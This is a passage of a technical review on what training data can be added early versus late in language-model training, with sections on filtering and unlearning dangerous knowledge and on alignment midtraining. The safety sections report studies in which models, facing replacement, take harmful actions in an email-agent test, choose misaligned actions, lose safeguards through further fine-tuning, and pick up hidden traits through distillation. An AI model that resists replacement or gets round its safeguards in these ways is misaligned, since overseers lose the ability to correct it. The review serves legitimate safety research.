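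A fair test has to match the early and late models on the amount of special data, the total amount of training and the proportions of the mix. The three main experiments each match only some of these. In all three, the model that sees the special data early also keeps training on it until pretraining ends. They therefore compare seeing the data throughout with seeing it only late, and none tests a model that sees it only early.

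### Reasoning data from the start

The largest test is *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Nvidia and three universities. The team trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One used only a general collection of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were questions with worked answers.

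The first of these three models got a large, varied dataset of uneven quality, whose answers averaged about 550 tokens. The second got a small dataset of 1.2 million examples, mostly mathematics, in which strong models reasoned at length and their answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The third got both datasets.

The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the small set. They also gave the model without reasoning data twice as much fine-tuning to see whether it could catch up.

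| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with doubled fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

(The tests after fine-tuning are harder, so the two columns aren't comparable.)

In their comparison, Akter and colleagues use 26.6 instead of 29.9 for the late model with normal fine-tuning, which makes doubling look more useful than it was. The 26.6 figure seems to be an average over three fine-tuning datasets. With the small dataset alone, doubling added about 4 points.

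The late model still scored lower than every early one, but only 3.3 points lower than the weakest. Three-quarters of that gap comes from one coding test, LiveCodeBench, on which the late model scored 14.6% and the weakest early model 24.8%. The late model was 2.5 points behind in mathematics and slightly ahead in science.

The late model also had much less reasoning data. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, or about 48 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, and 96 billion when doubled. The early models had the same 48 billion in fine-tuning, plus 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. The experiment therefore doesn't keep the total amount of reasoning data fixed, although Akter and colleagues describe the problem as dividing a fixed budget of it between the two stages.

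More fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the data that worked best in pretraining worked badly in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the three early models on the large set instead of the small one lowered their average score from 45.0 to 31.5. For the model pretrained on the large set, doubling the amount of that data in fine-tuning lowered its mathematics score by another 4.9 points. The researchers conclude that variety matters most in pretraining and quality in fine-tuning. These results also mean that the late model never had a good way to learn from the large set.

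### What the reported 19% measures

The paper's abstract reports a "19% average gain" from early reasoning data. This is the gap after RL between the model pretrained with no reasoning data and the model pretrained with both sets, the only two models to which the researchers applied RL. They averaged 37.9% and 56.7% on eight tests, a difference of 18.7 percentage points, or 49% in relative terms. The gain is an average over tests, not over the three models that saw reasoning data early.

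Akter and colleagues also say that the early model's lead widens at every stage of post-training. Their detailed scores don't support this. On the same eight tests, the lead was 20.8 points after fine-tuning, so RL narrowed it slightly. The stages affect the tests very differently, as the early model's lead in percentage points shows:

| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
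| GSM8K (school word problems) | 25.4 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 25.0 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Not tested | 25.1 | 19.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3.8 | 21.4 | 31.8 |

In mathematics and programming, the late model caught up a little at each stage, although on GSM8K it did so partly because the early model was close to the maximum score. On the competition problems it barely caught up.

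The MMLU lead grew mostly because the late model got worse. It scored 61.7% after pretraining, 52.1% after fine-tuning and 41.1% after RL, while the early model rose from 65.4% to 72.9%. The late model can't have lacked the knowledge, because it answered most of the questions correctly before post-training. Either fine-tuning on long, mostly mathematical answers made it forget, or it stopped giving its answers in a form that could be scored. The test setup also changed after pretraining, which might explain some of the drop. MMLU contributes 4 of the 18.7 points, and that part looks more like damage from the late training than a missing ability.

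The experiment has no model that gets its reasoning data in mid-training. A developer who wanted to improve the late model would probably train its checkpoint on up to 200 billion tokens of the large set, mixed with general text, before fine-tuning, rather than double the fine-tuning. Runwal and colleagues greatly improved the mathematical performance of finished base models in a similar way, with far fewer tokens. *Front-Loading Reasoning* shows that fine-tuning is a poor substitute for 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, but it doesn't show that the developer needs to train a new model from scratch.

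### Delaying the data within one run

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, held the amount of reasoning data fixed. They trained a 150-million-parameter version of Olmo 3 for 10,000 updates. Worked mathematics problems made up 20% of the tokens, and the rest was ordinary web text about mathematics. In the delayed runs, the model first trained on web text alone, so the remaining updates had to include all the worked problems.

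| Updates before the worked problems start | Their share of the mix afterwards | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

Huang and colleagues recommend mixing in reasoning data from the beginning because every delay made the model worse. That's reasonable advice for a developer who is about to start a run. But one who already has a checkpoint needs to know how much harm the delay does, and waiting until 40% of the way through raised the loss by only 0.027.

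The large losses are in the last two rows, where the share of worked problems changed as much as the timing. In a separate experiment without any delay, a 20% share worked best, with a loss of 1.608. The loss was 1.768 at 50% and 7.513 at 100%, because the model overfitted to worked problems repeated many times. So the model that waited for 8,000 updates may have done badly because it had no other text left to train on. Olmo 3's mid-training avoided this by keeping general text in the mix.

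Running the experiment with a longer final stage and a normal data mix would separate the effect of timing from that of concentration. This would take more compute than the other runs, but developers would want to know how much more. Huang and colleagues also measured only loss after pretraining, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning or RL would remove the difference.

### Small collections on one subject

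Many organisations have specialised text that isn't on the web, such as legal filings or clinical notes, and would usually fine-tune an existing model on it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should often include it in pretraining instead.

The researchers, mostly at the data company DatologyAI, used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering written music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They pretrained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, either of general text alone or of general text with up to 5% from one collection. Then they fine-tuned both kinds of model on that collection, stopping each when its loss on held-out text stopped improving. This made the comparison fair to models that had not seen the collection in pretraining, because they could make as many passes over it as kept helping.

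| Collection | Reduction in loss from early mixing | Pretraining tokens the late model needs for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times as many |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times as many |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times as many |

The early models also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues' explanation is that a model fine-tuned on a small collection quickly overfits, learning the exact text without getting better at new text of the same kind. The loss on held-out text began to rise after about five passes. In pretraining, the surrounding general text seems to prevent this. A model whose pretraining data included 5% music had gone through the collection 33 times before fine-tuning, and it still overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that was new to the collection.

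If the general text is what helps, adding some of it to fine-tuning might have the same effect. The researchers tried this, which is called replay, at 10% and 20%. It slowed the overfitting but didn't close the gap, and a late model with 10% replay stayed well behind an early model with none. They don't have an explanation for this.

Mixing in a small collection can also go on for too long. Baek and colleagues model the loss on held-out text as the sum of two parts:

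L(T) = [A × T^(−a) + C] + B × T^b

T is the number of pretraining tokens, and a and b are positive. As T grows, the bracketed term, which is the loss on the collection itself, falls, while the last term, which is the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text, grows. A larger share of specialised text speeds up both changes. For music, a 10% share was best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, but the growing gap made smaller shares better in longer runs. The best share was 2–5% at 200 billion tokens, and 2% beat 5% in still longer runs.

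#### A case where late was better

The researchers also tried a smaller music collection of 30 million tokens. For the late version, they took a checkpoint after 180 billion general tokens and trained it on 20 billion more, 1% of them music, then fine-tuned it as usual. This version did better than every version that included music from the start.

One of those other versions had 0.1% music throughout its 200 billion tokens, which comes to 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes over the collection. The late version had exactly as much music and the same total training, and it did better. This is a single result on a small collection, but it counts against any general rule that data should come as early as possible.

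#### Why the comparison favours a new model

In all of these tests, the early and late models had equally short pretraining. An organisation choosing between the two methods could fine-tune an open model trained on far more text, such as Qwen3-8B, which trained on 180 times as many tokens as the models here. If including music data in pretraining helps as much as training on 1.75 times as many tokens, a much longer general run might help more, although most of its tokens would have little to do with music.

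Baek and colleagues compare billion-parameter models that saw domain data early in pretraining with a general model three times the size. After fine-tuning, the smaller models beat the larger one on proofs, closed 81% of the gap on music and closed 23% on chemistry. The smaller models also take less compute to run, and the researchers estimate that after about a trillion tokens of use, the compute saved equals the compute used to pretrain them. However, models of both sizes trained on only 200 billion tokens.

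The gains from early data grew with model size, up to the 3 billion parameters tested, so they may not disappear in larger models. They were also larger when the subject was rarer in the general text. In a translation experiment with smaller models, early translation data reduced the loss by about 2% when a tenth of the general text was Japanese and by about 5% when almost none was. An organisation with unusual data and a heavily used model therefore has the best case for training from scratch.

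### Skills that may have to come early

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) makes the stronger claim that some skills are so basic that a model has to learn them in pretraining, and that teaching them afterwards takes about as long as pretraining did.

The paper, Part 4.2 of a series, covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. Most of them couldn't answer a simple question that takes two steps. For example, a text might give the birth years of Ana, Ben and Carla, and then say that Dev was born in the same year as Ben, and that two other people share the birth years of Ana and Carla. To answer when Dev was born, the model has to find Ben and then look up his year. Most models were right about a third of the time, no better than picking one of the three years at random. The best, which had 8 billion parameters, got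 about half right, but most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

These results show that models learn the skill very slowly from ordinary web text. They don't show that the skill is hard to teach later, because Allen-Zhu tested only base models and didn't try to teach it to any of them.

The claim about late teaching comes from two earlier parts of the series. In Part 2.2, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on artificial math problems and found that they became more accurate when the solutions included mistakes followed by corrections than when the same amount of text was error-free. According to Allen-Zhu, a model pretrained only on error-free solutions couldn't learn to correct mistakes from fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of added weights. Fine-tuning all the weights also failed unless it lasted about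 as long as pretraining.

The other study, Part 3.2, found that models could recall facts but struggled to classify or compare them without first writing them down. Allen-Zhu says that teaching models to do this without writing the facts down would again take continued pretraining rather than brief fine-tuning.

Even if that's right, a developer doesn't have to start from random weights. The long version of fine-tuning, which Allen-Zhu calls continued pretraining, works, though the developer may lose the saving in compute. It's hard to know what "as long as pretraining" means for an ordinary language model, because the models in Part 2.2 spent their whole pretraining on one kind of problem, while a general model spends most of its pretraining on text unrelated to the skill. The late training a general model needs might grow with the length of the whole run or only with the part that involves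 similar reasoning.

Results from mid-training suggest that models can learn at least some reasoning from far fewer tokens, since Runwal and colleagues used only a tiny fraction as many as Llama's pretraining. A model can sometimes make up for a missing skill by writing out the intermediate step, such as "Dev was born in the same year as Ben", before it gives the year. Mid-training and distillation are good at teaching models to write such steps.

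A direct test would cost roughly $1,000. Allen-Zhu has released the standard Transformer checkpoints, so anyone could train one on ordinary text mixed with two-step examples and see how long it takes to learn them. An 8-billion-parameter run took about 40,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $100,000, and training on another 10 billion tokens would take a hundredth of that.

### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

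A more general version of the argument is that pretraining limits all later training. It's mostly about RL, in which a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. On this view, RL makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, so the trained model can't solve more problems than the base model solves when given many attempts.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. RL expands the boundary if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model never could. If both can solve it but the trained model does so more often, RL has only improved efficiency.

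The trouble is that a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write any answer by chance, so in theory almost nothing lies outside the boundary. Researchers therefore use a fixed number of attempts, k. If the chance of success is p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts and a 23% chance in 256. A study with 64 attempts would therefore usually class the problem as impossible, while one with thousands would not. Such problems are also hard to learn through RL, because with eight attempts at a time, only about one group in 125 would contain a success to learn from.

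*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides evidence that a model's existing abilities limit what RL can add. The researchers took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after RL. They gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem. It solved 23.5% on the first attempt and all 29 within 64, so RL hadn't made any of them newly solvable. But GSM8K is easy by current standards, and a model can sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

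The same paper has a result that points the other way. When the researchers continued an RL run for 2,000 updates after it had apparently stopped improving, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when they ignored formatting mistakes. They conclude that short RL mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while longer RL can add a modest amount of real reasoning.

RL can also reach further if somebody chooses the problems carefully. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method with three steps:

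1. Sample the model many times to find problems at the edge of what it can solve.
2. For a small number of these, add guidance from a teacher, so that some attempts succeed.
3. Apply RL, which can now reinforce the successful reasoning.

This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL did, but the method is partly distillation because the teacher's guidance comes from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues' controlled arithmetic experiments give cleaner evidence. In those experiments, RL without a teacher made harder problems solvable when the training problems were only slightly beyond the model's range.

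RL therefore does have a ceiling on problems that a model almost never solves, but a developer can raise it with easier problems, longer training or outside help. The ceiling doesn't apply to continued pretraining, mid-training and distillation, because they supply correct text that the model doesn't have to generate itself. For example, RL improved Llama's AIME scores only after mid-training, so pretraining hadn't fixed Llama's limit.

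### How well each kind of improvement can come late

Facts depend on timing less than most abilities do, provided they appear often enough. In Apple's experiments with monthly web crawls, continued pretraining nearly matched retraining in loss on text from older months. After pretraining, however, models need a large amount of data to learn, so they struggle to learn from small collections. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford thesis, counts this among the basic limits of current models and proposes synthetic continued pretraining as a remedy. The same limit helps developers who filter dangerous material out of pretraining data.

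| Kind of improvement | Can a developer add it late? | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Yes, with replay. A small private collection also needs synthetic text that restates it. | Strong for facts that appear often on the web, moderate for small collections |
| Skill in one subject | Mostly. Early data reduced the final loss by 1–2%, but late data worked better for a very small collection. | Moderate. Baek and colleagues tuned the late models carefully, but used small models and short pretraining runs. |
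| Reasoning habits, such as working step by step | Yes, through mid-training or distillation. Fine-tuning alone recovers only part of the benefit of early data. | Strong that late training helps a great deal. Weak on whether it fully catches up, because Akter and colleagues didn't test mid-training. |
| Basic skills, such as two-step lookup and correcting mistakes | Possibly, but it may take long continued pretraining. | Weak. Allen-Zhu relies on artificial tasks for the claim about late teaching. |

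## Which safety properties can be added or removed without a fresh run?

Teaching a model new facts after pretraining is hard, which helps a developer who wants to keep it from learning something, such as how to make a biological weapon. If the model already has the knowledge, removing it so that it stays removed has so far taken about as much compute as training from scratch. Safety also depends on a model's dispositions, or what it tends to do with its knowledge. Developers can change these late in training with very little compute, but the change may not last.

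### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Most developers deal with dangerous knowledge in post-training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, which matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that further training can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred updates. They instead tried removing the dangerous text from the pretraining data.

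The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. A program first searched every document for about 6,200 technical terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. A small language model then classified each of the rest, about 8% of the pretraining documents, as keep or remove. A stricter version of the filter skipped the second step and removed every document with two or more of the terms. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

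The researchers tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are fairly harmless themselves. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Hazard-related biology | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Two-step | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Two-step | Two-step | 30.5% | 57.4% |
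| Two-step | Strict | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The strictness of the filter made little difference at either stage. But every filtered model had a filter at both stages, so the table doesn't show the effect of filtering only the mid-training data. That would probably achieve little, because the model would already have learned from 500 billion unfiltered tokens. The team has released an unfiltered checkpoint from the end of pretraining, so anyone could test this with about a tenth of the compute of a full run.

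The filtered models resisted relearning for 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards lasted. But 305 million is only 0.06% of the number of tokens the models had trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 10,000 updates can run more. They think the main obstacle would be finding good data, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

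Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using such passages. The two defences worked well together, but no combination in the study withstood further training and supplied passages at once.

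The team also tried adding documents with false biology to mid-training. It found no convincing benefit, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

A developer might also want to keep the knowledge for trusted users. Anthropic has studied a form of pretraining that confines such knowledge to separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. The developer would then not need to train two models, but would have to plan for the modules before pretraining.

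### Unlearning, then distilling

Unlearning methods train a finished model to do badly on one subject while keeping its other abilities. They take little compute, but the model can usually relearn the subject quickly. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why.

Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. They did the same with a model that started from random weights.

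When the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the others. The model that started from random weights was about as slow as the one that had never seen Korean. The three models had behaved almost identically before this test, so the advantage must have come from traces of Korean in the weights that didn't show in the outputs.

A developer doesn't normally have a model that never saw the unwanted data, since making one requires training from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the original model and distilled the result into a randomly initialized model. The distilled model resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model it was distilled from, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

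The student trained for as many updates as the original pretraining, so this method is a way of training from scratch. It mainly saves labelling, because unlearning needs labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires classifying every document.

To save compute as well, the researchers developed a version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

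θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. Distillation from the undamaged copy then restores the abilities the developer wants to keep. A larger α makes the removed abilities slower to relearn, but it also makes the distillation take longer.

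At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, reportedly with 60–80% of the compute. That figure counts only training updates, but each update also requires running a teacher as large as the student. Training takes roughly six operations per weight and running a model takes two, so the teacher adds a third to the compute. This raises the range to about 80–107% and removes most of the saving.

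The researchers also tried a much shorter repair on Google's Gemma-2-2B, using 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. UNDO made relearning slower, but the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by about 5 points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think a longer repair would have done better.

A company that already plans to distil a large model into a small one with random starting weights can add unlearning cheaply. Unlearning would probably help less if the small model started from trained weights, as Nvidia's pruned models do. The Korean experiment suggests that traces of the unwanted knowledge would survive in those weights.

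### Adding good behaviour early or late

Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend, including when it could gain by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Web text contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that do such things. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on this text makes models behave worse.

They used 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same two training stages as *Deep Ignorance*. Some of the training mixes included about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves well or badly. The tests described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The researchers wrote thousands of documents for each question in one set and none for the other set. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

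| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The opposite seems to hold for dangerous biology knowledge, where removing text worked and adding false text didn't. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

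Tice and colleagues also compared early and late insertion. One model saw 5.5 billion tokens of documents about aligned AI, spread throughout its training. Another finished its ordinary training without them, then trained on a billion more tokens, half from these synthetic documents and half replayed from earlier training data. After identical post-training, the early model made the misaligned choice 13.2% of the time and the late one 15.2%.

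The late model came within two points of the early model with one-eleventh as many synthetic tokens, and its extra training was 0.2% as long as a full run. It also lost less general ability, averaging 47% on seven tests, compared with 45% for early insertion and 49% without the added documents. Each kind of model was trained only once, so the two-point differences could be due to chance. Still, this is better evidence for late training than there is for reasoning data, where the largest study had no comparable late model.

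The tests are a weak measure of how a capable model would act, though. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and the added documents described situations like those in the test questions. The post-training also didn't include RL.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested a method applied late in training, using larger models and more realistic tasks. A model spec is a developer's document explaining how a model should behave and why. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents discussing a spec, then fine-tuned them on examples of the behaviour it describes.

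In a simple demonstration, different specs led two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to generalize differently from the same fine-tuning examples. Both specs called for the same preferences among cheeses, but one justified them by affordability and the other by American values. After fine-tuning on these preferences, the copy given the affordability spec came to prefer affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

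The main test put a model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that the company might replace it, and gave it a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Combining spec documents with fine-tuning reduced harmful behaviour far more than fine-tuning on good answers with written reasoning:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Spec documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
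| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The spec documents in the scaling tests came to 41 million tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than six GPU-hours at the speed Meta reached on Llama 3.1, not counting the writing of the documents. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning did as well given enough examples. Both methods then brought harmful behaviour close to zero, so the test could no longer show which worked better.

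### How easily later training overrides it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions in which this kind of training fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and its motive is either to follow a charter of fairness rules or to choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about one of these motives. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

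When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew against the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model trained to seek profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

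The training also transferred only partly to rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. After fine-tuning on the other charter rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed two uncovered rules 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI following them. This limitation is serious because developers want such documents to cover situations for which they have no examples.

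The effect of training on the charter also depended on the type of post-training that followed. On a newer Gemma model, it raised charter-following by 34% when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% when followed by RL without written reasoning. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Results from the large developers also conflict, according to Baines and colleagues' summary. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning, and found no clear improvement on more realistic tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for its models improved behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, and that the improvement could last through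 RL. The developers used different data and training methods, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

These failures show that documents added late in training can't make up for mistakes in the fine-tuning data. They don't show that a developer needs to start from scratch, because Baines and colleagues didn't train any model on the charter from the beginning of pretraining, and 164 conflicting examples might have overridden that training as well.

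### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also add dispositions that nobody intended to transfer. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment:

1. Tell the teacher in its system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation, that it loves cats.
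2. Have it continue thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", although its training data contained no words about animals. Filtering out mentions of the trait therefore can't prevent the transfer.

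Transfer of this kind should depend on the student and teacher sharing a base model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both start from weights θ₀, and a small change εv to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJv, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. One update that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

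Δθ = ηε JᵀJv

Here η is the learning rate. The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is:

v · Δθ = ηε |Jv|²

This can't be negative, so a small update never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, v is no longer the difference between them, and the argument no longer holds. Even with a shared start, the calculation guarantees only the direction of the first small steps, so the effect on behaviour may be too weak to notice. The calculation also applies only loosely to the number experiment, where the trait came from an instruction rather than a change in weights.

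Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (a/r) × BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, a is a scaling constant, and the rank r sets how narrow the tables are. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

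How strongly the student showed its teacher's trait also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model fine-tuned at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training. With an empty prompt, it did so in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% baseline. The trait is therefore easy to lose, but a developer who tests the student with a different prompt could also miss it.

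The title's claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA goes further than the evidence. The experiments use small open models and mostly test preferences about animals. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

Developers that distil their own models often meet the shared-base condition for subliminal transfer. DeepSeek's specialists, for example, come from the same base model as their student. In that case, ordinary copying is probably a larger risk than subliminal transfer, because the student learns directly from the teachers' probabilities on text that shows the teachers' habits. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs usually has a different base model, so subliminal transfer is less likely, but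 the student can still copy any behaviour that appears in the text.

### Losing safety training by accident

Further training can weaken safeguards even when the data are harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, the models that relied on circuit breaking quickly recovered their hazard-related knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover. Several earlier studies cited by the team, including one by Qi and colleagues from 2023, also found that harmless fine-tuning can undo safeguards.

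Behaviour learned in mid-training can fade in the same way. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues taught models eight rules of an invented programming language, then fine-tuned them on examples that used only four. At every size tested, the models got better at those four rules and worse at the other four. The experiment tested coding rules rather than safety rules, but a developer whose fine-tuning covers only part of a model spec might have the same problem. By contrast, Tice and colleagues report that the effects of their alignment documents persisted through harmless changes to their models' capabilities.

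A developer can probably repair some of the damage without starting again. Thinking Machines Lab used the original model as a teacher to restore instruction-following that its assistant had lost while training on company documents. The same method might restore refusals, but the lab didn't test that. The method also wouldn't remove any knowledge that had resurfaced.

The developer also has to notice the damage first. In Baines and colleagues' experiment with trading crews, the model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crew could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it. Questions about the charter's rules would not have revealed the change, which appeared only when the model had to choose a crew.

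## How often do AI developers train a new base model?

Release histories suggest that large developers often keep a flagship base model for about a year and release several models from it in that time. Continued pretraining, distillation and RL can improve an existing model enough that a developer can put off training a new one. But closed developers often don't disclose which models share a base, so some claims rest on press reports, which are weaker evidence than a developer's own statement, and others are only inferred from prices, dates and version numbers.

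### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek has one of the clearest histories. It released V3 in December 2024 and V4 about sixteen months later. In between, it built R1, V3.1 and V3.2 on V3's weights. R1 gained its reasoning ability through RL. For V3.1, DeepSeek continued V3's pretraining on about 840 billion tokens, mainly so the model could handle longer text. Converting the model to sparse attention for V3.2 took another 946 billion. The two runs together used about 12% as many tokens as V3's original run, which used 14.8 trillion. V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion, so it can't simply be V3 with more training.

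V3's pretraining took about 57 days, and DeepSeek then used the resulting base model for more than eight times as long. The length of the run therefore probably wasn't the main reason for the wait for a new base model. Training one also requires a tested design, new data and enough chips. A release history also leaves out any runs that the developer abandoned.

It's harder to say whether Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 counts as a new base model. Moonshot started from the base model of Kimi K2, which it had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and says it continued pretraining on about 15 trillion more, a mix of text and images. K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so the 6ND rule gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the continuation. That's nearly as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's entire pretraining used, and it would take about 50 days on DeepSeek's cluster.

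Moonshot reused K2's weights and design, so K2.5 isn't a new base in the strict sense. K2.5 has 30 trillion tokens of training in total, but Moonshot only had to add 15 trillion to K2's, rather than start again on all the data. But that update was as large as many developers' full pretraining runs, so a model that shares a base with an earlier one isn't necessarily cheap or quick to make.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 series

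OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* identifies it as the model codenamed Spud. Before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Spud was "a new base" and "a new pretrain". He said it had perhaps two years of research behind it, which is not the length of the training run. Brockman was in a good position to know, because he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the computing infrastructure for such runs.

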